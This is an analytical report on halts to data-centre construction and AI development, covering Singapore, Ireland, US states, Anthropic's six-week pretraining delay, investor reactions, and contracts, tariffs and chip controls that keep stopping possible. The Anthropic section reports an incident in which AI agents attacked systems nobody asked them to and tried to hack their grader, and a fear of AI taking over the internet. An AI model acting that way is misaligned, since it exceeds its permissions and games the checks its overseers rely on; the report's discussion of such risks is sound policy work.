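Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. It has little land and generates nearly all its electricity from imported gas, and data centres were using about 7 percent of that electricity by 2020. The government ended the halt in 2022 by inviting companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity under strict energy-efficiency requirements. In 2023 it chose four bidders, who shared about 80 megawatts (MW), less than a tenth of the capacity of a one-gigawatt campus. A year later it announced plans for at least 300 MW more.

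Developers spent those years building across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, which became one of Asia's fastest-growing data-centre markets. The moratorium protected Singapore's grid but probably did much less to limit total construction in the region.

The halt on new data-centre connections in Dublin came from the energy regulator and the grid operator rather than from planners. Data centres used 5 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2015 and 14 percent in 2021, according to the Central Statistics Office. In November 2021 the regulator told grid companies to judge new applications by location and by whether the data centre could generate its own power or cut its demand at peak times. EirGrid, the state-owned company that runs the high-voltage network, then indicated that it did not expect to connect more data centres around Dublin until 2028.

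The halt on new data-centre connections in Ireland did not affect companies that already had connection contracts, and they kept expanding. Because so much growth was already under contract, data centres' share of Ireland's electricity use grew by half in the first three years of the halt, reaching 22 percent in 2024.

The regulator replaced the halt with a new policy in December 2025, about two years early. A new data centre must now provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests. After a grace period, it must also match at least 80 percent of its yearly consumption with new renewable electricity generated in Ireland. Ireland relies heavily on corporation tax from American technology companies, which gave the government a reason to welcome the change, but that does not show that tax was the deciding reason for it.

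Singapore and Dublin both had unusually many data centres when they stopped approving more. A simple theory of lock-in would instead predict that the places with the most invested would be the least willing to restrict the industry. Loudoun County in Virginia also fits this theory poorly. It has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which provide more than a third of its general revenue, yet in 2025 it ended the rule that let developers build them in some areas without a vote by elected officials.

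A concentration of data centres seems to create taxpayers, workers and landowners who want the industry to stay, but it also uses up electricity and land that neighbours want for other things. The likely result is a restriction on new data centres that leaves existing ones alone. Those may even become more valuable because nobody can build competitors nearby.

### American states and towns

In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to stop approvals of data centres of 20 MW or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, and the legislature failed to override the veto, although some news reports describe Maine as the first American state to ban large data centres. Mills thought a temporary halt was reasonable, and said she would have signed the bill if it had made an exception for a data centre planned at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

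The Jay project had local support in a town that had lost its main employer, so Mills may have judged it worthwhile on its merits. Even so, Maine shows that a restriction can be blocked before much has been invested, since the project was still a plan and the state had almost no large data centres to protect.

New York went further in 2026 and paused permits for data centres of 50 MW or more. That covers any large AI campus, but developers can still build smaller sites, and the pause does not close data centres that already have permits.

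Local opponents have had more success than state legislators. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, and the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and not all of them are bans. Most of the votes were held where opponents had organised, so the results may not reflect opinion elsewhere.

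According to the news site Capital B, opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Most of these objections would apply equally to a data centre used to stream films. Some voters may also have wanted to slow AI, but the ballots had no question about that.

Counts of blocked projects show that opposition is growing, although some also include delayed projects. Heatmap, an energy news and research company, found that developers cancelled at least 25 American projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. The cancelled projects would have used 4.7 gigawatts (GW). Data Center Watch, run by the AI security firm 10a Labs, put the value of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025 at $64 billion. Opponents had blocked only $18 billion of that, or 28 percent, and delayed the rest. The Financial Times's figure of 47 large projects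 for 2026 also combines blocked and delayed projects.

For comparison, nearly 6 GW of large data centres opened worldwide in 2025. Developers often announce more sites than they expect to build, so this comparison does not show that opponents removed almost half of the industry's growth. A town that refuses a proposed site may change only where the company builds.

### The case against moratoria

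The industry's main argument is that data centres pay for themselves, because they bring in a great deal of property tax and need few public services. A data centre with 50 permanent staff, for example, adds hardly any children to local schools. Loudoun County's budget supports this argument, but the argument is weaker in states that give data centres large tax exemptions, as Virginia does for sales tax.

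The industry also disputes that data centres raise everyone's electricity bills. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer can lower the average price by sharing the cost of existing lines. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown fastest tended to have smaller price rises over the previous five years, and sometimes price falls after adjusting for inflation. But the grid had some spare capacity during that period. Once a utility has to build new power plants and lines for data centres, the cost can exceed the extra revenue from the data centres, as the study for Virginia's legislature warned.

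Free-market critics object mainly to using a ban instead of a price. They would charge a data centre the full cost of any scarce power or water it uses and let the owner decide whether to build. They argue that a moratorium stops clean, quiet sites that would cover their full costs as well as noisy ones that would not, and that it protects the owners of existing data centres, whose buildings caused the complaints, from competition.

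This argument is strongest for electricity and water, which utilities can meter. Noise, the look of a site and the loss of farmland are harder to price, and a local council may have no power to set electricity rates. A short moratorium can also give officials time to work out the right charges. Dublin and Singapore ended their halts with conditions close to those the critics recommend, although Ireland took four years to settle on them.

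Critics add that companies will build somewhere else, and Johor is evidence of this. That outcome satisfies residents worried about their own water supply, but not anyone hoping that local bans will slow AI.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. The second was that, in an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and had tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

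Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

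Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The wait is an experiment, and Amodei would like the law to require a longer one, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

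Anthropic is also moving staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following them from the teams that build models. These moves may show more commitment than the delay, because a company can catch up on a late training run more easily than it can replace 100 experienced researchers.

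The delay and the halt to releases are, taken literally, a development pause at one company, but they are the kinds of pause that cost a company least. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, kept selling its existing models and gave up none of its data centres.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to use the time and chips for later stages of training, which would make the delay part of a normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. The evaluators who have begun working inside Anthropic could settle the question if they were free to publish what they saw.

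### How much time the measures buy

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, instead measured the delay by how long it postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the median in the group's model is two to three days, about 6 percent of the six weeks, though the forecasters think the true figure is slightly higher.

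The postponement is so short because pretraining is only one way models improve. While the run waits, researchers can keep testing better methods on the models they have, and then use those methods in the run. Amodei and the forecasters may both be right, since a delay could make a company lose its place in the race without much changing when someone finishes it.

The forecasters think the waiting period would matter more, because it would apply again to every new model. The table gives their median estimates of how long two versions would delay the automation of work by AI.

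| Waiting period before a new model helps with AI research | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout AI's rapid improvement | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These figures come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and the forecasters say the range of possible results is wide. They also assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make a series of small improvements without waiting, and the proposal's effect would probably be smaller.

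Anthropic's 14-day wait is voluntary and applies only to Anthropic. If a competitor does not wait, the policy may affect which company automates AI research first more than when that happens.

### Why Anthropic will not stop

In his November essay Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. Anthropic had earlier objected to pausing alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the September essay, quotes the company's statement that one laboratory's pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

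Lifland and his colleagues think companies should pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. They would then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and would resume the research only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, they would proceed as slowly as the United States could without losing.

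The main disagreement is about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two, if well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues expect it to take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they think a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough.

Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and he warned in September that slowing down by more than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. An extra year or two would use up the whole lead and probably more. His plan therefore also needs either an agreement with China or a longer lead, which he hopes export controls on chips will help to provide.

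### How other laboratories and critics responded

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three of Anthropic's rivals endorsed the September essay within nine hours: Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

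These endorsements commit the companies to little. None of the three executives named a training run that his company would delay, and "pacing" can mean almost anything until somebody sets a limit. David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the campaign was a bid for "regulatory capture" (rules that protect the companies that helped to write them) or an election trick. Anthropic's November measures partly meet his challenge, because no law required them.

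Other critics doubt that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when it called for restraint. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and thinks this is a reason not to trust the industry to regulate itself.

Some of the strongest criticism came from people who share Anthropic's fears about AI. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. A former employee who had resigned over safety concerns spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

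Amodei answers that a leading company can start a "race to the top". He says that when recruits tell Anthropic's competitors they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the competitors become more interested in adopting it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that this happens, but objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by staying at the front Anthropic also pushes others to build more capable AI faster, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

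The federal government's response has been mixed. President Trump called the threats from AI "a hoax" in September and played down the need for regulation. But Amodei reports that a later White House accord on advanced AI supported embedded evaluators across the industry and that the administration set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents.

### What investors did

Investors are among the groups most likely to resist a slowdown. In September Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) quoted Chuck Carlson, who runs an investment firm, as saying that shareholders would demand continued growth from OpenAI and Anthropic once the companies were publicly owned. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial share offering on record. It tested Carlson's prediction soon afterwards, when it announced the training delay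 11 days after its shares began trading.

The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Shareholders evidently did not punish the company for a short delay. The rise does not show that they welcomed the delay, because they may have ignored it and bought because of weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI.

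The market's reaction to the September essay fits the view that suppliers have more to fear from a slowdown than the companies that buy from them. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 percent, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were separating the companies that need AI spending to continue from those that could profit by cutting it. A slowdown would let hyperscalers keep more of their cash but would reduce chip suppliers' sales. One day's prices are weak evidence, especially since investors were also worried about interest rates and oil.

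Spending plans barely changed after the September essay. The table compares the four largest hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending forecasts, collected by Fitzgerald, from before and after the essay.

| Company | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $175 billion | $170 billion |

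Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range, and Microsoft's cut was due to late deliveries from suppliers, not caution about AI. Alphabet is the most informative case because Hassabis, its chief scientist, had endorsed the slowdown. Alphabet left its forecast unchanged, and *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026) reports that the company expected a large increase in 2027.

This does not make Hassabis a hypocrite, because Google also needs data centres to run existing models, and by October it had already ordered or built much of what it would pay for that year. The forecasts for 2027 are a better test, but the companies gave them before Anthropic announced its delay. In September, Bank of America analysts expected the four companies and Oracle to spend about $795 billion in 2026 and $1.08 trillion in 2027.

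Investors sometimes reward a company for planning to spend less. In late October Oracle told investors that its capital spending would fall in its 2029 financial year and that its free cash flow would then exceed $30 billion. Its shares rose by as much as 13 percent. Oracle's reasons were financial, but the episode shows that shareholders can push a heavily invested company to spend less as well as more.

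### Investment or competition?

Anthropic's behaviour fits the theory that heavy investment discourages stopping, but it fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that no company wants to fall behind. It chose measures that did not affect its existing products or data centres, and its chief executive rejected stopping or pausing AI development. The two explanations predict different responses to a rule that binds every company. A company that fears only its competitors should accept such a rule, while one that needs growth to pay for its computers should oppose it.

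Amodei's support for legal limits on the whole industry is therefore some evidence that competition is the main obstacle. He wants governments to be able to block the training or use of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. His support is still untested, because Congress has not passed a law that would cost Anthropic much money, and a company can favour limits in general while lobbying against each specific proposal.

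The change since 2023 also goes against the simplest version of the lock-in theory. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause that year, AI companies had invested far less than they have now, and none stopped. Amodei says he thought a pause made little sense then, because researchers could learn little from such weak models about the dangers of later ones. By late 2026, with hundreds of billions of dollars of computing on order, Anthropic had delayed a training run. But the evidence of danger had grown along with the investment, so nobody can say how much further Anthropic would have gone with less money at stake.

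A six-week delay loses companies too little money to show what they would do if a pause threatened their ability to pay their debts. A better test would come if Anthropic were still unsatisfied with its security in January and a competitor were about to release a stronger model. Anthropic would then lose customers by extending the delay, while still owing its suppliers for the computers.

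## Rules and contracts that keep stopping possible

A company or government can stop a project much more cheaply if it prepared for the possibility before spending most of the money. Since the early 2000s, Britain and Norway have been trying to make officials consider a public project's likely cost while they can still reject it. Both now set more realistic budgets, but it is less clear how many bad projects they have stopped.

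### Compulsory uplifts in Britain

A review for the British Treasury in 2002 found that 50 large public projects had cost, on average, 38 percent more than estimated. A year later the Treasury made reference class forecasting compulsory, so officials must add an uplift to their estimates.

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared those results with 39 large transport projects that Britain approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The later projects went over budget by 5 percent on average, and 62 percent stayed within budget, compared with a target of 50 percent. American transport agencies, which used computer simulations of risk instead, aimed to keep 70 percent of projects within budget and achieved 53 percent.

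The uplifts probably explain only part of this improvement. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which tend to have smaller overruns than railways or tunnels. A higher budget also shrinks an overrun without making the project cheaper. A project estimated at £100 million that costs £138 million has an overrun of 38 percent. If officials had added a 31 percent uplift to the estimate, the same project would have been only about 5 percent over budget.

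The higher figure is still useful, because ministers see a cost closer to the real one before they approve the project. But managers may spend the extra money because it is there, and planners who expect an uplift may lower their own estimates. Flyvbjerg expected uplifts to achieve little where promoters deliberately understate costs, while Kahneman thought they would help if an independent body checked the figures. Park sees the British results as support for Kahneman, though the data do not show which of the original estimates were dishonest.

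Park left out cancelled projects, so the study cannot show whether the uplifts stopped any. They did not stop HS2, which the government approved for construction in 2020, when the rule had been in force for 17 years. HS2's benefits now look far smaller than its costs.

### Independent review in Norway

In Norway, outside consultants under contract to the finance ministry have reviewed the budgets of large state projects since 2000. Since 2005 they have also reviewed an earlier choice, such as whether to link an island to the mainland by bridge or tunnel, or keep the ferry. *The quality assurance scheme*, by NTNU's Concept programme, a university research group that studies these projects, gives the threshold for review as 1 billion kroner (roughly $100 million), or 300 million kroner for digital projects.

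Hanssen (2025), in *The Norwegian state project model*, a presentation by a finance ministry official, reports what happened after each review.

| | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| What the consultants check | Choice of solution, including doing nothing | Budget and plan for carrying it out |
| Who then decides | Cabinet | Parliament |
| Projects | 128 | 237 |
| Rejected or put on hold | 71 (55%) | 29 (12%) |

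Large Norwegian state projects usually keep to the budget parliament sets. *Cost and schedule performance in large government projects* (2024) found that 111 of them cost on average 5 percent less than parliament had budgeted, and that three in four came in under budget. But they finished ten months late on average, and only about a third met both budget and schedule. The Norwegian government's *The State Project Model* explains that a budget is normally set to give an 85 percent chance of avoiding an overrun. Only about 75 percent avoided one, so the estimates still seem slightly optimistic.

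Odeck concludes in *The impact of external quality assurance of costs estimates on cost overruns* that the reviews have reduced overruns on Norwegian roads. But *Governance regimes for large transport infrastructure investment projects*, which compares Norway with Sweden, attributes much of Norway's success to larger budgets. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol also found that the estimated cost of Norwegian roads still rose by 30–50 percent during early planning, before approval, and hardly at all during construction. In 2017 the finance ministry responded by setting a cost target at the first review and requiring planners to take large increases back to the cabinet.

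It is unclear how many projects the reviews have stopped. Jordal, Samset and Whist (2018), in *Statlige KS-prosjekter som har stoppet opp*, found that 21 of the 104 projects that had been through the first review, about 20 percent, had been withdrawn, rejected or put on hold. Hanssen's figure is much higher, at 71. Even if all 24 projects reviewed since the 2018 count had stopped, the total would be only 45, so either many older projects stalled later or the two counts use different definitions. Projects on hold may also just be waiting for money.

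Doubts about need or benefits were the most common reason for stopping, though most projects had several problems. The consultants only advise. One project, Oslo's bid for the 2022 Winter Olympics, was withdrawn when the government refused a financial guarantee. Ministers rejected a new university campus in Trondheim and later approved it. Only two of the 104 projects, an artillery system and a satellite project, stopped after approval.

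Politicians can also bypass the process. According to the comparison of the two countries, Sweden's government set up a special commission to promote high-speed rail even though it knew the project would fail its own transport agency's cost-benefit test.

Norway's rule covers private and local projects if the state finances or guarantees any part of them. A similar rule elsewhere would require an outside review before a government guaranteed loans for an AI campus. It would not cover the many campuses that companies build with private money alone. Norway exempts its oil and gas investments and the state companies that pay for their own projects.

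### Building in stages

A private developer can keep a similar choice open by building part of a campus first. The developer then has the right to build the rest later but no obligation to, which economists call a real option.

Suppose a campus costs $40 billion to build. Over its life it will earn $60 billion if demand is strong and $20 billion if demand is weak, after running costs and in today's money. The developer can commit the whole $40 billion now, or it can spend $10 billion on a quarter of the campus, which will earn a quarter of the income, and decide whether to spend the other $30 billion after a review has shown how strong demand is.

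If demand is weak, committing everything loses $20 billion. Building in stages loses only $5 billion, because the developer will not spend another $30 billion to earn another $15 billion. If demand is strong, staging has a cost, D, because most of the campus opens later. With p as the chance of strong demand, staging is better if

(1 − p) × $15 billion > p × D

Carnegie's researchers estimated that a year's delay costs a data centre a little over 5 percent of its lifetime value. The later part of this campus would earn $45 billion, so a one-year review makes D about $2.4 billion.

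| Chance of strong demand | Expected profit, all at once | Expected profit, staged | Highest D at which staging is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $4.0 billion | $8.6 billion | $10 billion |
| 80% | $12.0 billion | $13.1 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 90% | $16.0 billion | $15.3 billion | $1.7 billion |

With these invented figures, staging is better unless the developer is more than about 86 percent sure of strong demand. D is much higher for a developer that would lose its main customer by opening late, which is why competition pushes companies to commit early.

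How the developer divides the work also affects whether stopping is a realistic option. Suppose it first spends $25 billion on buildings and power for the whole campus and leaves $15 billion of computers for later. Even if demand is weak, it will spend the $15 billion to earn $20 billion, unless someone offers more than $5 billion for the campus without computers. The review would almost never stop the project. To keep that option, the first stage should be a small campus that can operate by itself.

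### Contracts that let a company leave

*Pop goes the compute?* (Owen, 2026), a construction lawyer's guide, describes how to write these stages into contracts. The developer first pays a contractor only for design and surveys, then signs a second contract for preparing the site and connecting utilities, and commits to the main building last. The developer can stop before each new signature. The developer can also put money for the work in escrow, and a third party releases it as the contractor finishes each part. If the developer cancels, the contractor keeps the payment for completed work and the developer gets the rest back.

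A termination-for-convenience clause lets the developer cancel without proving that the contractor was at fault. Developers want to pay only the cost of clearing the site plus a modest share of the contractor's lost profit, while contractors want to recover all their losses. Some contractors also insist that the developer settle every disputed bill before cancelling, which could delay the cancellation just when the developer is short of cash.

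Computers make up about two thirds of the cost of a site, so when the owner orders them affects its ability to stop more than most clauses in the construction contract do. Bryant reports that Amazon typically buys servers and network equipment only a few months before a data centre opens. Until then, Amazon would lose much less by stopping than the announced cost of the site.

Tenants can have exit rights too. Nscale, a London start-up, has a $44.6 billion contract to supply Anthropic with computing from a campus in West Virginia. Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract* gives the reported terms as six years and about 460 megawatts (MW). Bryant found in Nscale's share-sale documents that Anthropic may be able to end the contract "without liability" if Nscale delivers late, and that Nscale gets only limited relief for supply-chain delays.

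This clause protects Anthropic from late construction. The published description does not suggest that Anthropic could use it to pause training for safety reasons if the computers arrived on time. A clause for that purpose would let the customer suspend payments if a government ordered a pause, or if independent evaluators found a model too dangerous to develop further. Nscale's lenders would then bear part of the cost, so they would probably ask for higher interest or a guarantee from someone else. Many landlords and lenders already insist on contracts that prevent tenants from leaving over delays.

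Exit rights also do little to stop a site from operating. The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale* reports that Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the West Virginia campus in March 2026 but withdrew that summer, and Anthropic took its place.

### The Ohio tariff

In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator approved special terms for new data centres served by AEP Ohio, one of the state's main electricity companies. A data centre of more than 25 MW must pay each month for at least 85 percent of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including four years for the site to build up its demand. The developer must also show that it can afford the payments and must pay an exit fee if it abandons the project.

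In Ohio, a data-centre company that asks for 500 MW pays for at least 425 MW, even if it draws only 250 MW. Washington's public utilities signed similar take-or-pay contracts for nuclear plants, but there the utilities and their customers faced the bill.

AEP Ohio had requests for about 30 gigawatts before the tariff and 13 gigawatts afterwards. The drop suggests many requests were speculative, though some developers may have taken real projects to other states. The tariff's main weakness is that a bankrupt developer may be unable to pay, so other customers are protected only up to the value of its collateral.

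The tariff also has two opposite effects on how hard it is to shut down a data centre. An owner that shuts down must still pay for most of its grid capacity, so it saves less by stopping. But other customers' bills no longer depend on the data centre staying busy, so they have less reason to oppose a shutdown. The second effect may well matter more, because electricity is a small part of an AI site's costs and utilities have millions of customers who vote.

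### Tax breaks and permits

If a tax break has an expiry date, supporters need a majority to renew it, rather than opponents needing one to end it. When Virginia's legislature studied its sales-tax exemption for data centres in 2024, the exemption was due to end in 2035, but companies could keep it until 2040 or 2050 if they met targets for investment and jobs. Those extensions weaken the expiry date and reward companies for committing more money. A fixed date without such extensions would leave the legislature freer to decide.

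Permit conditions work best when officials announce them before construction. Germany had to compensate nuclear companies partly because it had promised them extra years of operation. A company that accepted a limit in its original permit would have a weaker claim. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets the grid operator cut off new users of 75 MW or more during an emergency. Data centres can therefore agree to let an outside party switch them off, at least for a few hours, as a condition of connection.

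Conditions imposed after approval can change a project. According to Marciniak, in 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre near Santiago and required a new assessment of how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew its design and said a new proposal would use air cooling.

Most permits concern land, water, noise and electricity. A permit could also forbid training runs above a certain size, but a local planning office would have no practical way to check what the computers were doing.

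### Public money with safety duties

A government has the most influence over a company just before giving it a loan, a guarantee or land. President Biden's January 2025 order would have required companies that built AI data centres on federal land to help assess the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order six months later, before anyone had built on those terms. Duties written into a signed contract or a law would have been harder to remove.

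The penalty for breaking a safety duty should also be one that officials would be willing to enforce. They would be reluctant to force a company into default for skipping a safety test if taxpayers had guaranteed its loan. They could more credibly threaten to reclaim a grant or charge a large fee. Companies that take no public money would escape these duties.

### Enforcing a pause through chips

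The measures above mostly affect who builds and who pays. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose stopping large training runs directly. One of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. They want an international "Compute Pause Button" that would keep developers from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing. Their main tools are:

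- a registry that tracks advanced chips from the factory to the user
- identity checks on people who buy or rent large amounts of computing
- limits on chip production and exports
- chips that enforce a ceiling on the number of calculations, or work only with a licence that the owner must renew

If AI training licences expired unless renewed, regulators could pause training by refusing to renew them. Continuing would require a decision, as it does when a tax break expires.

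One ceiling that appears in regulatory proposals is 10²⁵ calculations for a single training run, about half of what outside researchers estimate for GPT-4. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The time needed is

time = 10²⁵ ÷ (number of chips × 0.4 × 10¹⁵)

If a pause capped training runs at 10²⁵ operations, the Abilene site, with the equivalent of about a million H100s, could reach the cap in seven hours. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need 29 days, and renting it would cost about $19 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per chip-hour. Inspectors would therefore have to watch many small clusters. With a cap of 10²⁷, the same cluster would need almost eight years, so a pause that covered only very large models would be much easier to enforce.

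Better training methods make this harder over time. If they halve the computing needed every year, then after three years a developer could stay under the ceiling and still train a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing as the ceiling allows. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel lower the ceiling quickly, using broad tests of what models can do. But each reduction brings smaller clusters under the rules, so inspectors have more clusters to watch.

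Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from running existing models, because the same chips do both. A full shutdown would be easier to verify, since any large cluster drawing power would be suspicious, but it would cost far more. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware controls are not ready, and the millions of chips already in use would lack any controls that need new hardware. The United States and China would both have to let outsiders check sites that they regard as vital to their security.

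### Who each measure protects

| Measure | Mainly protects | Effect on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Uplifts and independent review | Taxpayers | None, unless the project needs public money |
| Building in stages | Owners and lenders | Less computing later if the owner stops |
| Ohio tariff | Other electricity customers | None directly |
| Termination clauses | The company that can leave | Make a pause affordable only if they cover one |
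| Expiring tax breaks | Taxpayers | May slow new computing capacity |
| Ordinary permit conditions | Neighbours and the grid | May slow new computing capacity |
| Public money with safety duties | The public | Direct, but only for companies that take the money |
| Limits on computing for training | The public | Stop or delay large training runs |

The Ohio tariff is the clearest case of a measure that protects only ratepayers. A company can meet all its terms and still train any model it likes, so regulators should not expect the tariff to make AI safer. Voters who want slower AI development would need a different rule.

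### Costs and side effects

Developers object that conditions make borrowing more expensive. Suppose a developer of a one-gigawatt site borrows $12 billion over 20 years for the facility and $26 billion over five years for computers. If the conditions lead lenders to raise the interest rate from 7 to 8 percent, annual payments rise by about $260 million, or 3 percent of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. A profitable company could absorb that. A condition that might stop all income for months could raise the rate much further, or lead lenders to refuse the loan.

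Companies may also build somewhere else, as they did in Johor when Singapore stopped approving data centres. A tariff still protects local electricity bills when a project moves away, but the move could defeat the purpose of a limit on training. Proposals for a computing pause therefore concentrate on chips, which only a few companies can make, and on agreements between governments.

Conditions that require collateral or long payment commitments favour cash-rich companies. Google can promise 12 years of payments more easily than a start-up can. These conditions screen out developers who could not finish their projects, but they also give the largest companies a greater share of the industry. Regulators would have fewer companies to inspect, but those companies would have more money to spend on opposing further rules. Allowing smaller developers to commit to one phase at a time would reduce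 the large companies' advantage, provided that the payments for each phase could cover its share of grid costs.
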